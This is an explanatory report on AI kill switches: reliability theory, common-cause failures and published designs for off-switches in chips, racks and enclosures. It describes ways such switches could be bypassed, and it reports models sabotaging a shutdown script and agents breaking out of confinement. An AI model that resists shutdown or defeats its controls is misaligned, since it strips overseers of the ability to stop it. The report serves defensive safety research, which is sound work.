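# Can physical shutdown mechanisms stay reliable against a capable AI system?

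## What a physical shutdown mechanism is and what it must stop

A physical shutdown mechanism is any physical means of stopping the computation that an AI system runs on. It may be a circuit inside a chip that blocks further calculation, a relay that cuts power to a row of servers, or a switch that disconnects a whole building from its electricity supply. Factories, refineries and railways have long relied on emergency stops, but their use on AI hardware is recent, so none has a long service record there. AI is also an unusual case because the switch may sit idle for years before anyone needs it, and the system it controls may be able to act against it.

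### What an AI model runs on

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. It can't produce an answer until a computer loads the weights and carries out an enormous number of calculations with them. The leading models need accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators mount accelerators in servers, stack the servers in racks about the size of a fridge, and link the racks with a fast network so that many chips can work on one job. The buildings that house the racks are called data centres. One of them, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI.

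Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Less than half of the power goes to the chips, according to Epoch AI, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest. Racks that draw well over 100 kilowatts need liquid piped directly to the chips, according to *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* (The Next Platform). If an accelerator at full load loses its coolant, it must soon slow down or switch off, so computation depends on cooling almost as directly as on power.

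*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of electricity from the grid connection, through the building's distribution network and energy storage, to the voltage regulators beside each chip. The paper argues that engineers have to judge reliability across this whole system because its parts interact. The path has many places where someone could cut the power to stop the computation, but much of the equipment along it is there to keep the chips running when something upstream fails.

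### The levels at which it can be stopped

In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches*, a short guide to the options. It divides them into "intervention levels", which run from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. The owner need not be the company that developed the model. Action at each level can be narrow or broad, and broad action disrupts more activity unrelated to the incident.

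Four of the levels are physical. At the chip level, a circuit in the accelerator stops it from computing, for instance when a permission has expired. The manufacturer has to build this circuit in. At the server or rack level, staff disconnect particular machines and leave the rest of the data centre powered. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that cameras or visiting inspectors could confirm such a disconnection.

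Shutting down a whole building requires cutting both its main and backup power. This also stops any other computing in the building, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing important non-AI machines alongside AI chips. A utility can also disconnect the site from the grid, but this alone may not stop anything. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how several data centres switched to their own backup systems when a transmission line failed in July 2024.

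The levels also differ in how ready they are. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, saw no technological hurdle to controls applied at the data centre. They put controls built into the chips in their lowest category, which covers technology that has no working prototypes or has important aspects still undefined.

An AI system can continue to act after its model loses power. Many current AI systems are agents, which combine a model with an ordinary program that turns the model's output into actions such as sending an email or placing an order. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that the program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. If someone shuts down the model's servers, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. Cutting the power also doesn't undo messages already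 sent or payments already made, and it may destroy logs that investigators would need.

### The vocabulary of safeguards

Safety engineers have settled terms for how safeguards work and how they go wrong, and most have a familiar counterpart.

A mechanism is *fail-safe* if losing power, a signal or a component leaves the system stopped. The parking brakes on a heavy lorry work this way. Air pressure holds them off, and if the air leaks out, springs clamp them on. A mains-powered siren with no battery is the opposite, since anything that cuts its power also silences it.

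A *dead man's device* stops a machine unless someone keeps holding the device or renewing permission. On a lawnmower, for example, the engine or blade stops when the user lets go of the bar on the handle. The chip-level equivalent is an *operating licence*, a signed permission, limited in time or use, that the accelerator needs to keep working. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, 2026), suggests sending a message every minute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licences that last long enough, days for example, for operators to restore a broken connection before the chips stop. If permission had to be renewed every minute, a brief network fault could halt a data centre, but a licence lasting days could let a chip go on computing for days after the authorities had decided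 to stop it.

A *vigilance device*, or alerter, requires a periodic action and stops the machine if it doesn't receive one. For example, some cars with assisted steering warn a driver who has left the wheel alone for too long, and then slow to a halt.

Two more terms concern tampering. A *tamper-evident* object keeps marks that an inspector can find later, like the plastic ring that snaps when someone first opens a bottle, so its usefulness depends on the inspections that follow. A *tamper-responsive* object reacts at once. A crude example is the ink tag on a coat in a shop, which ruins the coat if someone forces it off. Computing hardware usually reacts by erasing secret keys or disabling the device. A *secure enclosure* is either kind of protection built around a chip, a server or a rack.

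A household smoke alarm illustrates the terms used to describe safeguard failures. If the alarm stays silent in a fire because its battery is flat, that is a *failure on demand*. If it goes off over burnt toast, that is a *spurious trip*. Pressing the test button is a *proof test*, a periodic check for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until a fire. Such tests are often partial. The button may show that the battery and horn work, but not that smoke can reach the sensor. A *bypass* is anything, authorised or not, that leaves a safeguard in place but stops it from working, such as a wedge under a self-closing fire door.

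A shutdown mechanism that works can also go unused. Perez describes the death of a man caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A proof test would not have found this problem, which can affect any mechanism that depends on a person deciding to use it. This is partly why dead man's devices are appealing, since they stop the machine when people do nothing.

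### Four things a mechanism may face

Wear is the mildest of the four. Contacts corrode, batteries run down and relays stick. These failures are unintentional, and the usual remedies are duplicate parts and regular proof tests.

Careless or hurried staff can also disable a safeguard, though they seldom want it to fail in an emergency. A technician may silence a sensor that trips too often in order to finish a job, or forget to reconnect a breaker after maintenance. Duplicating a part protects well against wear, such as a relay sticking, but hardly at all against this kind of bypass, because the same person can bridge both relays on the same afternoon.

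Management may also have reasons to tolerate this. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that incentives discourage using a kill switch, even where one would be trivial to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Those costs also give an owner little reason to be strict about a safeguard that keeps tripping.

A hostile human with physical access looks for the weakest point and chooses when to attack, so failure rates calculated from random faults are little guide to what they can do. The attacker may also be the hardware's owner. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that an AI developer might try to extract a model's weights from its own secure hardware, and would find this much easier than an outsider. A seal that deters a visiting contractor does little to stop a company or government that keeps the machine in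 its own building for years.

The fourth is an AI system acting through software and people. It cannot directly handle equipment in the data centre, so what it can do depends on the accounts, networks and machines its program can reach, and on the people it can deceive or persuade. Perez regards such a system as a break with earlier technology because a train resists the brake only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

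Defences against an intruder with tools may be irrelevant here. An enclosure that detects drilling will not detect a valid-looking command sent over the management network, or an authorised technician who opens the cabinet on a forged work order. A manual breaker with no network connection is largely out of reach of software, but anyone with the key to the room can interfere with it. On-chip licences depend on signing keys held elsewhere. Petrie lists theft of these keys as an attack that would bypass the off-switch completely, and he proposes shared control of the keys and strong physical protection for them.

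Other publications draw similar distinctions. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, because the trouble ends once the connection between the systems is broken. For an AI that works against its operators, he recommends measures that escalate step by step, because such an AI adapts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to verify emergency mechanisms against both human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, includes protection against exploitation by the AI in its definition of interruptibility, which requires that operators can stop an agent at any point and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it.

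### The limit set by copies elsewhere

A switch stops hardware that somebody has located. It doesn't affect copies of the model running elsewhere, and copies are easy to make. Barnett puts the hardware needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

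How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends on where it is running. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while the system remains inside data centres. Once it has spread widely over personal computers, they think it is unclear whether shutdown is technically feasible. Vermeer makes the same distinction in his interview with Hall. Locally, he says, "you literally unplug a cable", but doing it worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that strong systems already run across multiple computers, so there is no single plug to pull even before a system has escaped.

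The few-GPU figure is only the minimum for running the model. A system that needed thousands of instances or very long computations to do serious harm would still need a lot of hardware, and large sites are the easiest to find. Physical shutdown is therefore most useful for closed models in known buildings, and of little use once the weights are public.

### Why the question became pressing

In 2025 researchers reported that some leading models had sabotaged a shutdown script during experiments to finish a task. That year Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told an industry conference in Santa Clara that safety "has to be built into the hardware". In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their confinement and attacked another company's systems. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month, but the bill's switch would not be a physical one, as the German broadcaster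 DW explains.

Ho complained that current safety work is mostly in software and takes the hardware for granted, including the ability to pull the plug. According to The Next Platform, he said that "the models are really devious" and that he wanted to make sure the plug could be pulled, though he was not claiming that it couldn't be. He proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration fabric of AI clusters (the layer that assigns work to machines), sensors in the chips to detect abnormal patterns of computation, and protected areas of the processor to enforce safety policies. He made these proposals in a conference talk, with no published design or test behind them, and orchestration is largely software, so his kill switches would be only partly physical. The talk still carries some weight because it came from the person responsible for hardware at a leading AI developer.

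### What the evidence can contribute

Because there is so little direct experience with shutdown mechanisms on AI hardware, most of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Reliability theory gives the probability that a rarely used safeguard will fail when needed, and shows how that probability changes with the interval between tests, but its standard calculations assume that nobody is trying to break the safeguard. Published designs for AI off-switches show which attacks their inventors foresaw, but do not prove that the switches work. Laboratory tests of tamper-responsive hardware provide stronger evidence, though they are better at showing that an enclosure can be beaten than that it is secure, because another team with more time might succeed where one failed.

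Accident investigations in the rail, nuclear, oil and fuel-storage industries show in detail how a safeguard became useless over months of ordinary work, often with several people aware of it. Investigators study cases that went wrong, so failure rates have to come from operating data, which also counts successful stops. Surveys can show how often workers disable safeguards and what they gain by it, but only as far as workers will admit it. Real power losses at data centres are the closest thing to a full-scale trial of cutting the supply, though everyone on site was trying to keep the machines running. Only the record of AI behaviour gives direct evidence about a machine that tries to prevent its own shutdown, and so far that record mostly covers software commands, with very little on breakers and relays.

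## How reliability theory treats a safeguard that rarely acts

An emergency stop can stay broken for years until someone tests it or needs it, whereas people notice the same day if a pump in constant use breaks. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have a standard method for estimating how likely such a hidden fault is to be present when the safeguard is needed. The method is based on two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC): IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants. Neither deals with AI data centres, but a relay that cuts power to a rack can stick just like one that stops a pump.

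### One device and its test interval

The method counts dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the safeguard unable to act. If the device's diagnostics detect a fault, staff can often repair it within hours, so it adds little to the total. Undetected failures, such as relay contacts that have welded shut, usually account for most of it. L is their rate, in failures per hour, and T is the time between proof tests.

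Just after a successful test, the device works. If L is constant, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is very nearly Lt while that number is small. The probability climbs in almost a straight line from zero to LT, so its average over the interval is half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ L × T / 2

The same result follows from how long a hidden fault lasts. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undiscovered for half the interval.

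Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* uses the example of a device that fails twice per million hours and has a proof test once a year (every 8,760 hours). The failure rate multiplied by the test interval, L × T, is 0.0175, and the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.009. The device would therefore fail to work in roughly nine emergencies out of 1,000. On average, it is out of action for about 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. If tests lapse for five years, the probability rises to about 0.044, or 16 days out of action a year.

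The standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the range for SIL 1 as 0.1 down to 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 ends at 0.00001. The switch just qualifies for SIL 2 with yearly tests, but drops to SIL 1 if it is tested only every five years.

An owner would struggle to notice any of this from experience. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that an owner who tested the device once a year would take about 56 years, on average, to find that it had failed. Even if the true failure rate were five times higher, the device would still have about a 40% chance of passing ten yearly tests in a row. L therefore has to come from pooled records of many similar devices, and nobody has such records for off-switches built into AI chips. Few safeguards of any kind, reactor shutdown systems among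 them, have a long enough measured record to check the estimate against.

The simple formula also assumes that a test finds every fault and leaves the device as good as new, but real tests miss some faults. In an example from the 61508 Association, closing a shutdown valve during a test shows whether it moves and how fast, but not whether it leaks once shut, and leaks make up 15% of its failures. Missed faults remain until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment. If the switch above were tested every year, but the tests missed 15% of its faults and the owner replaced it after ten years, its average probability of failure would be about 0.021, which is SIL 1.

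The Association also analyses a complete system that protects a pipeline from excess pressure, with three pressure sensors, a controller and two valves. The system cuts the risk by a factor of 717 if tests are assumed to be perfect, and by 295 if they are realistic. In the basic version of the calculation, the valves account for about four-fifths of the failure probability and the controller's electronics for less than 0.2%. In a data centre, the equivalent of the valves is the breakers and contactors that interrupt the current. Opening them stops the computation, so staff have good reason to leave them out of a test, but a test that doesn't open them probably misses the parts most likely to fail.

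Repairs also affect the probability of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices with half the failure rate used above and a repair time of one month. If staff disconnect only the faulty device, repairs add about 0.00004 to the probability of failure. If they disconnect both and keep the plant running, repairs add about 0.0015, many times more than all the hidden faults together. If they stop the plant during the repair, repairs add nothing. The operator of an AI cluster would face the same choice whenever its off-switch needed repair.

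### Two devices and the causes they share

Adding a second switch to the same power line, so that either can cut the supply, greatly improves reliability if the two fail independently. The probability that both are dead is then (Lt)², which averages (LT)²/3 over the interval between tests. With yearly tests, that average is about 0.0001, close to a hundred times better than one switch. It is slightly higher than the product of the two switches' separate averages because both are most likely to be dead late in the interval.

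Two switches in the same cabinet rarely fail independently. They may come from the same faulty batch or corrode in the same damp air, or the same technician may set both wrongly. Engineers usually allow for this with the beta factor, the fraction of failures that disable both devices at once. They treat these shared failures as failures of one imaginary extra device that can disable the whole pair. With a beta of 10%, independent failures contribute about 0.00008 and shared failures contribute 0.1 × L × T / 2, or about 0.00088. The total is about 0.00096, roughly ten times the figure for an independent pair, and over 90% of it comes from shared causes. If the same 10% applied to three identical switches, adding the third would only reduce the total to about 0.00088.

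The result now depends on beta, which is hard to know. The 61508 Association says engineers typically take the most cautious value available without evaluating it properly, and its example uses 10% for sensors and valves. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites an industrial emergency stop for which the stop button's beta is also set at 10%. The button and controller in that example qualify for SIL 3, but the paper warns that another installation would have to redo the full calculation for its own devices.

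Field data suggest that a beta of 10% is not especially cautious. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They recommend betas from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's handbook had used 5 to 7%. For emergency shutdown valves they recommend 12%. Raising beta from 10% to 12% would move the pair of switches from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The installations also differed widely, with some having no shared failures in a given equipment group and others far too many, so even a well-founded average is a poor predictor for a particular site.

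Bao, Shorthill and Zhang point out that most redundant safety systems in nuclear plants use similar digital platforms or software, so one software fault could disable all of them. Similarly, if an off-switch were built into 100,000 identical chips, a mistake in the circuit design would be in every chip, and beta for that mistake would be 100%.

A design mistake doesn't have a failure rate like L either. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that hardware methods rely on measured random failures, whereas software fails systematically, from a definite cause that only a design change can remove. She is writing about AI models, but the argument applies equally to an off-switch's firmware. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* adds that the standard average measures how much of the time a device is unavailable. Software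 with a dormant error is still available, because it starts when called and only then gives the wrong result. An off-switch could therefore have an excellent calculated average and still fail every time a particular situation arose.

### Voting and false trips

With several devices, designers must decide how many have to call for a stop before the machine stops. "One of two" means either device is enough, "two of two" requires both, and "two of three" requires any two. The choice affects both missed stops and false trips, often in opposite directions. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand say that the safer an arrangement is against missed stops, the more prone it is to false trips.

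The table uses the same failure rate as before, with yearly tests. The other assumptions are that each device trips falsely once a century, that each of 100,000 chips has its own voting arrangement, and that a tenth of each kind of failure has a shared cause.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | False stops a year across 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Single device | 0.0088 | 1,000 |
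| One of two | 0.0010 | 1,900 |
| Two of two | 0.0166 | 100 |
| Two of three | 0.0011 | 100 |

A two-of-two arrangement is nearly twice as likely as a single device to miss a real emergency, since a failure in either device blocks the stop. Two of three does almost as well as the best option in both columns but needs a third device. The remaining false stops in the bottom two rows come almost entirely from shared causes. The 10% there is a guess because, as Lundteigen and Rausand note, false trips and missed ones may have different causes. For example, a jammed actuator can keep a valve open but cannot make it close early.

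If 100,000 chips each had one shutdown device that tripped falsely once a century, the fleet would have about 1,000 false stops a year, or nearly three a day. When many chips work together on one job, a stop in one may interrupt the others. Limiting the fleet to one false stop a year would require each chip to average 100,000 years between false trips.

Moving the switch from each chip to a higher level makes false stops rarer but larger, with the same average loss. If the chips sat in 2,000 racks of 50, and each rack's switch tripped falsely once a century, there would be 20 stops a year, each affecting 50 chips. One switch for the building, tripping falsely at the same rate, would stop all 100,000 chips once a century. The average is 1,000 chip stops a year whether the switch is on the chip, the rack or the building. A company training a large model might well prefer fewer, larger stops,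 while a company serving thousands of separate customers might not.

IEC 61508 classes a false trip as a safe failure because the machine ends up stopped. Lundteigen and Rausand contrast this with OREDA, an oil-industry reliability database that treats false trips as critical because production suffers. Their paper *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008) also lists stress on the equipment and hazards during the restart as harms of false trips. In their slides, they add that repeated false alarms may make the people who work with the safeguard lose confidence in it, which is serious when those people also maintain it.

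### Fail-safe designs and designs that need power

Some switches need electricity or a signal to act. One common kind of circuit breaker opens when a pulse of current reaches its trip coil, so it can't open remotely if the supply to that coil is dead. Lundteigen and Rausand advise counting such a shared supply as a separate item that can defeat the whole system. If a battery behind the pair of switches were dead 1% of the time, the pair's probability of failure would rise from about 0.001 to 0.011, and adding more switches on the same battery would not improve it.

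In a fail-safe switch, current holds the contacts closed, so losing power stops the machine. Chip licences work on the same principle. This design doesn't prevent supply faults, but it makes them cause false trips instead of missed stops. That trade-off is hard to accept in a data centre, because the owner has paid for batteries and generators so that a brief supply fault won't stop the chips.

Fail-safe design helps when power or a signal disappears, but not when the contacts have welded together or a faulty or compromised controller keeps sending the signal to continue. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin describes a programmable safety breaker in a large building that should cut the supply when it detects a current leak. An intruder who altered its firmware could make it let current flow regardless.

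### When an opponent chooses the moment

The average probability of failure on demand is the long-run fraction of time during which the device cannot act. It equals the chance of failure in an emergency only if the emergency's timing is unrelated to the device's condition. That assumption is reasonable for most fires and pressure surges but poor for an opponent, who can wait for a better moment. Someone who knew only the test dates could act late in the interval, when the probability is LT instead of half that. Someone who knew that the device was not working, perhaps because they had disabled it, would face no uncertainty, so the yearly figure of 0.009 would be irrelevant to them.

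Demands may also come more often than the designer expected. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the standard average for safeguards that act less than once a year. With one emergency a decade, a switch with an average failure probability of 0.009 would fail to act in an emergency about once in 1,100 years. Ladkin describes how an intruder could turn a malfunction that engineers expected once a year into a daily event. The risk estimate would then be wrong even if the failure rate was accurate.

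The assumption that failures are independent is no more reliable. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, observes that safety analysts may treat unlikely events as random or unconnected, but an attacker might be able to cause them in any pattern. Analysts often don't examine such combinations at all. Langner (2017) criticises the practice of showing only that no single failure is disastrous and treating two simultaneous failures as outside the assumptions.

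Engineers usually multiply the failure probabilities of separate layers of protection. That works for physical faults, because industry keeps a plant's control system and safety system apart, down to their sensors and power supplies. But a data link often connects the two, and an intruder who controls one may be able to reach the other through it. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds successful attacks to the equations and finds a limit on their probability. As the probability approaches that limit, the required hardware reliability rises towards infinity, and beyond it no hardware is reliable enough.

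Suppose, for example, there were a 1% chance that an intruder had disabled both switches in the pair above. The probability of failure would rise from about 0.001 to 0.011. Even perfect relays would reduce it only to 0.01, so money spent on better relays would be largely wasted.

The 1% in that example is invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would get a real figure. Tantawy and colleagues say there are no agreed data on the success of attacks comparable to the data on component failures, and they set their own values partly from experience in testing. Ladkin thinks it is a mistake to assign a probability at all, because an attack depends on whether someone knows of a weakness, can exploit it and wants to, all of which can change overnight while the equipment stays the same. His argument seems right for a single site facing a particular opponent. An insurer with records of thousands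 of attacks might still find frequencies useful, but nobody has such records for AI systems attacking their own off-switches.

Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell argued the other side in a 2016 mailing-list discussion titled *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, saying that at the most extreme reliability targets "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan". His reasoning was that, given enough time, accidents can produce nearly anything malice can, so a system properly designed for those targets already covers most attacks that matter for safety. He made an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components, which are the main way to defeat a duplicated off-switch. A switch rated at SIL 2 or 3 also falls far short of the targets he had in mind.

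According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, engineers following the general standard, IEC 61508, should analyse security threats if malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable, and the process-industry standard, IEC 61511, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. The chapter judges these clauses insufficient against weaknesses already found in nuclear plants. The fields of safety and cybersecurity have still not settled on a common approach, and *Bridging risk paradigms from cyber threats to safety impacts* (Fulford, Wylie and Stiff, 2025) describes them as working from different ideas of risk.

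### What survives

A calculated failure probability is still useful as a best case, because a switch that fails 4% of the time through neglect won't do better against an opponent. But against an opponent, the SIL no longer gives the chance that the switch will work, and a beta measured on oil platforms doesn't measure how easily one person or program could disable two devices. False-trip rates remain a fair guide to how much the safeguard will disrupt ordinary operation, unless someone triggers false trips deliberately to make the owner lose patience with it.

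Counting the devices an opponent must compromise is still useful when multiplying failure probabilities doesn't make sense. To prevent a stop, the opponent has to disable both devices in a one-of-two arrangement, any two in a two-of-three arrangement, but only one in a two-of-two arrangement. Triggering one device is enough to cause a false stop in a one-of-two arrangement. These counts hold whatever the failure rates are, provided that disabling one device doesn't also disable another.

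That condition is the reason for diversity, which means using devices that work on different principles and come from different makers. A manual breaker and a circuit inside the chip have few weaknesses in common, unlike two copies of the same circuit, which share all of them. Menon and Vidalis caution that diversity and redundancy do not translate well from safety to security. For example, every additional device gives an attacker something else to examine, and a networked device may open a way to the others.

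Testing also keeps much of its value, since a test that cuts the power will reveal a disabled switch whether the cause was corrosion or sabotage. Frequent tests limit how long a bypass can last. For a given number of tests, the standard calculation gives the lowest average probability of failure when the tests are evenly spaced, but against an opponent it may be worth accepting a somewhat higher average to make the dates unpredictable. Passing a test does not rule out sabotage the next day. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, add that attackers become more capable during the life of the equipment, which may shorten the time it remains adequate. This matters particularly for a circuit fixed in a chip, because the models running on that chip can improve every few months.

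The most useful principle to carry over is to keep the safeguard separate from the system it has to stop. In Tantawy and colleagues' equations, an attacker cannot reach the safety system through the control system if the two have no data link or the link is completely secure. For an AI system, this means a switch that takes no commands, readings or software updates over any network the AI can reach. Such separation is easier to design than to maintain. The chapter on the IEC standards describes nuclear plants where supposedly isolated networks had undocumented internet connections and operators charged their phones from control room computers.

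## Published designs for off-switches in AI hardware

An off-switch for AI hardware can work by licence, where the chip runs only while it holds a current permission, or by command, where the chip runs until it receives an authenticated message to stop. Neither kind has advanced far beyond written designs and simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and rated off-switches inside chips as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

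### Thousands of small switches on one chip

The most detailed licensing design is James Petrie's, published in September 2025 as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block works independently, in five steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner passes this number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
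3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The one-time number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so the block holds no secret that a thief could use to forge licences. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a restarted chip can't compute until it receives new licences.

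Each block controls a small piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. The whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and most of it is the signature check, which uses roughly 9,000 logic gates. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would barely be enough once designers add defences against people who measure or disturb the circuit from outside. But even if each block were five times larger, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors, and a designer could use fewer blocks.

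Petrie wants thousands of blocks so that an attacker can't defeat the mechanism by disabling just one. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them, then repeat the work on each additional chip. The chip will also still stop if a few blocks fail at random. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from causes that the blocks share, such as a design mistake or a weakness in the signature algorithm. A weakness in the algorithm is a more serious worry now that AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

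Petrie's remedy is to vary the design of the blocks. Some could use a different signature algorithm, some could replace the random number with a counter, and some could use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share a long list of secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence would have to contain the right selection from it. Every licence reveals some of the bits, so he suggests issuing these licences monthly instead of daily. If the cryptography in the other blocks failed, the chip might therefore run for up to a month before the blocks without cryptography stopped it.

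The drawback of so many switches is that any of them may trip falsely. For a chip with 10,000 blocks to average one false stop a century, each block would have to average a million years between false trips. The blocks consist of ordinary transistors, which makes this target easier to meet than it sounds. If these transistors fail no more often than the others on the chip, the blocks will add only about 0.5% to its faults.

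Delivering the licences may be harder. A site with 100,000 such chips would need a billion licences at each renewal, one for every block. After a power cut, it would need them all at once because every allowance would have reset to zero. An authoriser that could sign 20,000 licences a second would take about 14 hours to restart the site. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses in one of his calculations, the restart would take under an hour and a half.

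### Licensing through firmware

More than a year earlier, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had proposed a simpler scheme that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Each licence is a small signed file that lists the number of the chip it is for, how many clock cycles it permits and its own serial number. When the chip starts, the firmware checks for a licence with the right chip number, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any already used. It then records the serial number, adds the permitted cycles to a meter and lets the chip run. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence. The paper's example licence permits a million billion cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

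The chip must already be able to reject unauthorised firmware and block a return to older versions. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 can do both. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months, compared with two to four years for a licensing system built into new hardware.

The firmware scheme is weaker because its security depends entirely on one program. If the manufacturer signs a release that contains a flaw, owners can exploit it indefinitely on any chip they don't update. Someone who obtained the signing key could write firmware with no licence check. Petrie also accepts that the scheme is vulnerable to physical attacks, though he thinks they would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

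Intel sells licences that unlock extra features in some of its processors, so the basic idea works commercially. But its customers have much less to gain from cheating than a company or government whose AI programme has lost its permission. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that chip security has traditionally protected a user's secrets from other people, whereas with an off-switch the user may be the attacker. Ordinary security features were not built to withstand an owner who has unlimited time alone with the chip.

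### Interlocks and secure enclosures

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the control in a separate processor beside the accelerator. This "guarantee processor" checks whether the accelerator's work complies with agreed rules, which authorised parties can update later. In their preferred version it acts as an interlock, so all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. It can also require a licence and block the accelerator's use when the licence runs out.

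The paper describes the network card as the most promising place for an interlock, since a third party could replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. Putting the interlock there would speed up deployment but limit what it could stop. In Nvidia's large racks, 72 accelerators exchange data over their own internal links, and the network cards connect the rack to other racks. Blocking the cards would break up a training job that spanned many racks. However, the accelerators inside one rack might keep computing with the data they already had, and a single rack is more than enough to run a leading model. A complete off-switch would therefore also need a way to disable the accelerators.

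Ansari calls the processor a single point of failure because it alone does the work of Petrie's thousands of blocks. It needs a secure enclosure to prevent physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough if the only aim is to check past compliance. To enforce a shutdown, the enclosure must detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the intruder can remove the control. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to disable the accelerator, including a voltage surge from charged capacitors and a small quantity of reactive material on the chip's surface.

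Heat makes an AI chip harder to protect from tampering than a bank's encryption module. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small fan heater. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A barrier around both would have to let air or liquid through but keep tools out. The proposed barrier for air cooling is a metal foam with no straight path to the inside. The proposal for liquid cooling is a closed loop that transfers its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

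The sensors must also keep working when someone unplugs the machine, which requires a battery. If the battery goes flat, the enclosure may stop detecting intrusions without anyone noticing. A fail-safe version would treat the flat battery as an attack and could destroy a working accelerator. One alternative derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but its check can take seconds, and the system must respond to some attacks within milliseconds.

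Large enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. They also contain more parts that can break, and staff should ideally never open them once sealed. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. At that rate, a sealed group of 72 accelerators would account for about one interruption every 26 days. Many interruptions need only a restart, so repairs would be less frequent, but they would still be needed regularly over the life of the equipment. They suggest including spare accelerators so that the group can keep working after a few have failed. This works better in racks where every accelerator connects to central switches than in grids where each one passes data to its neighbours.

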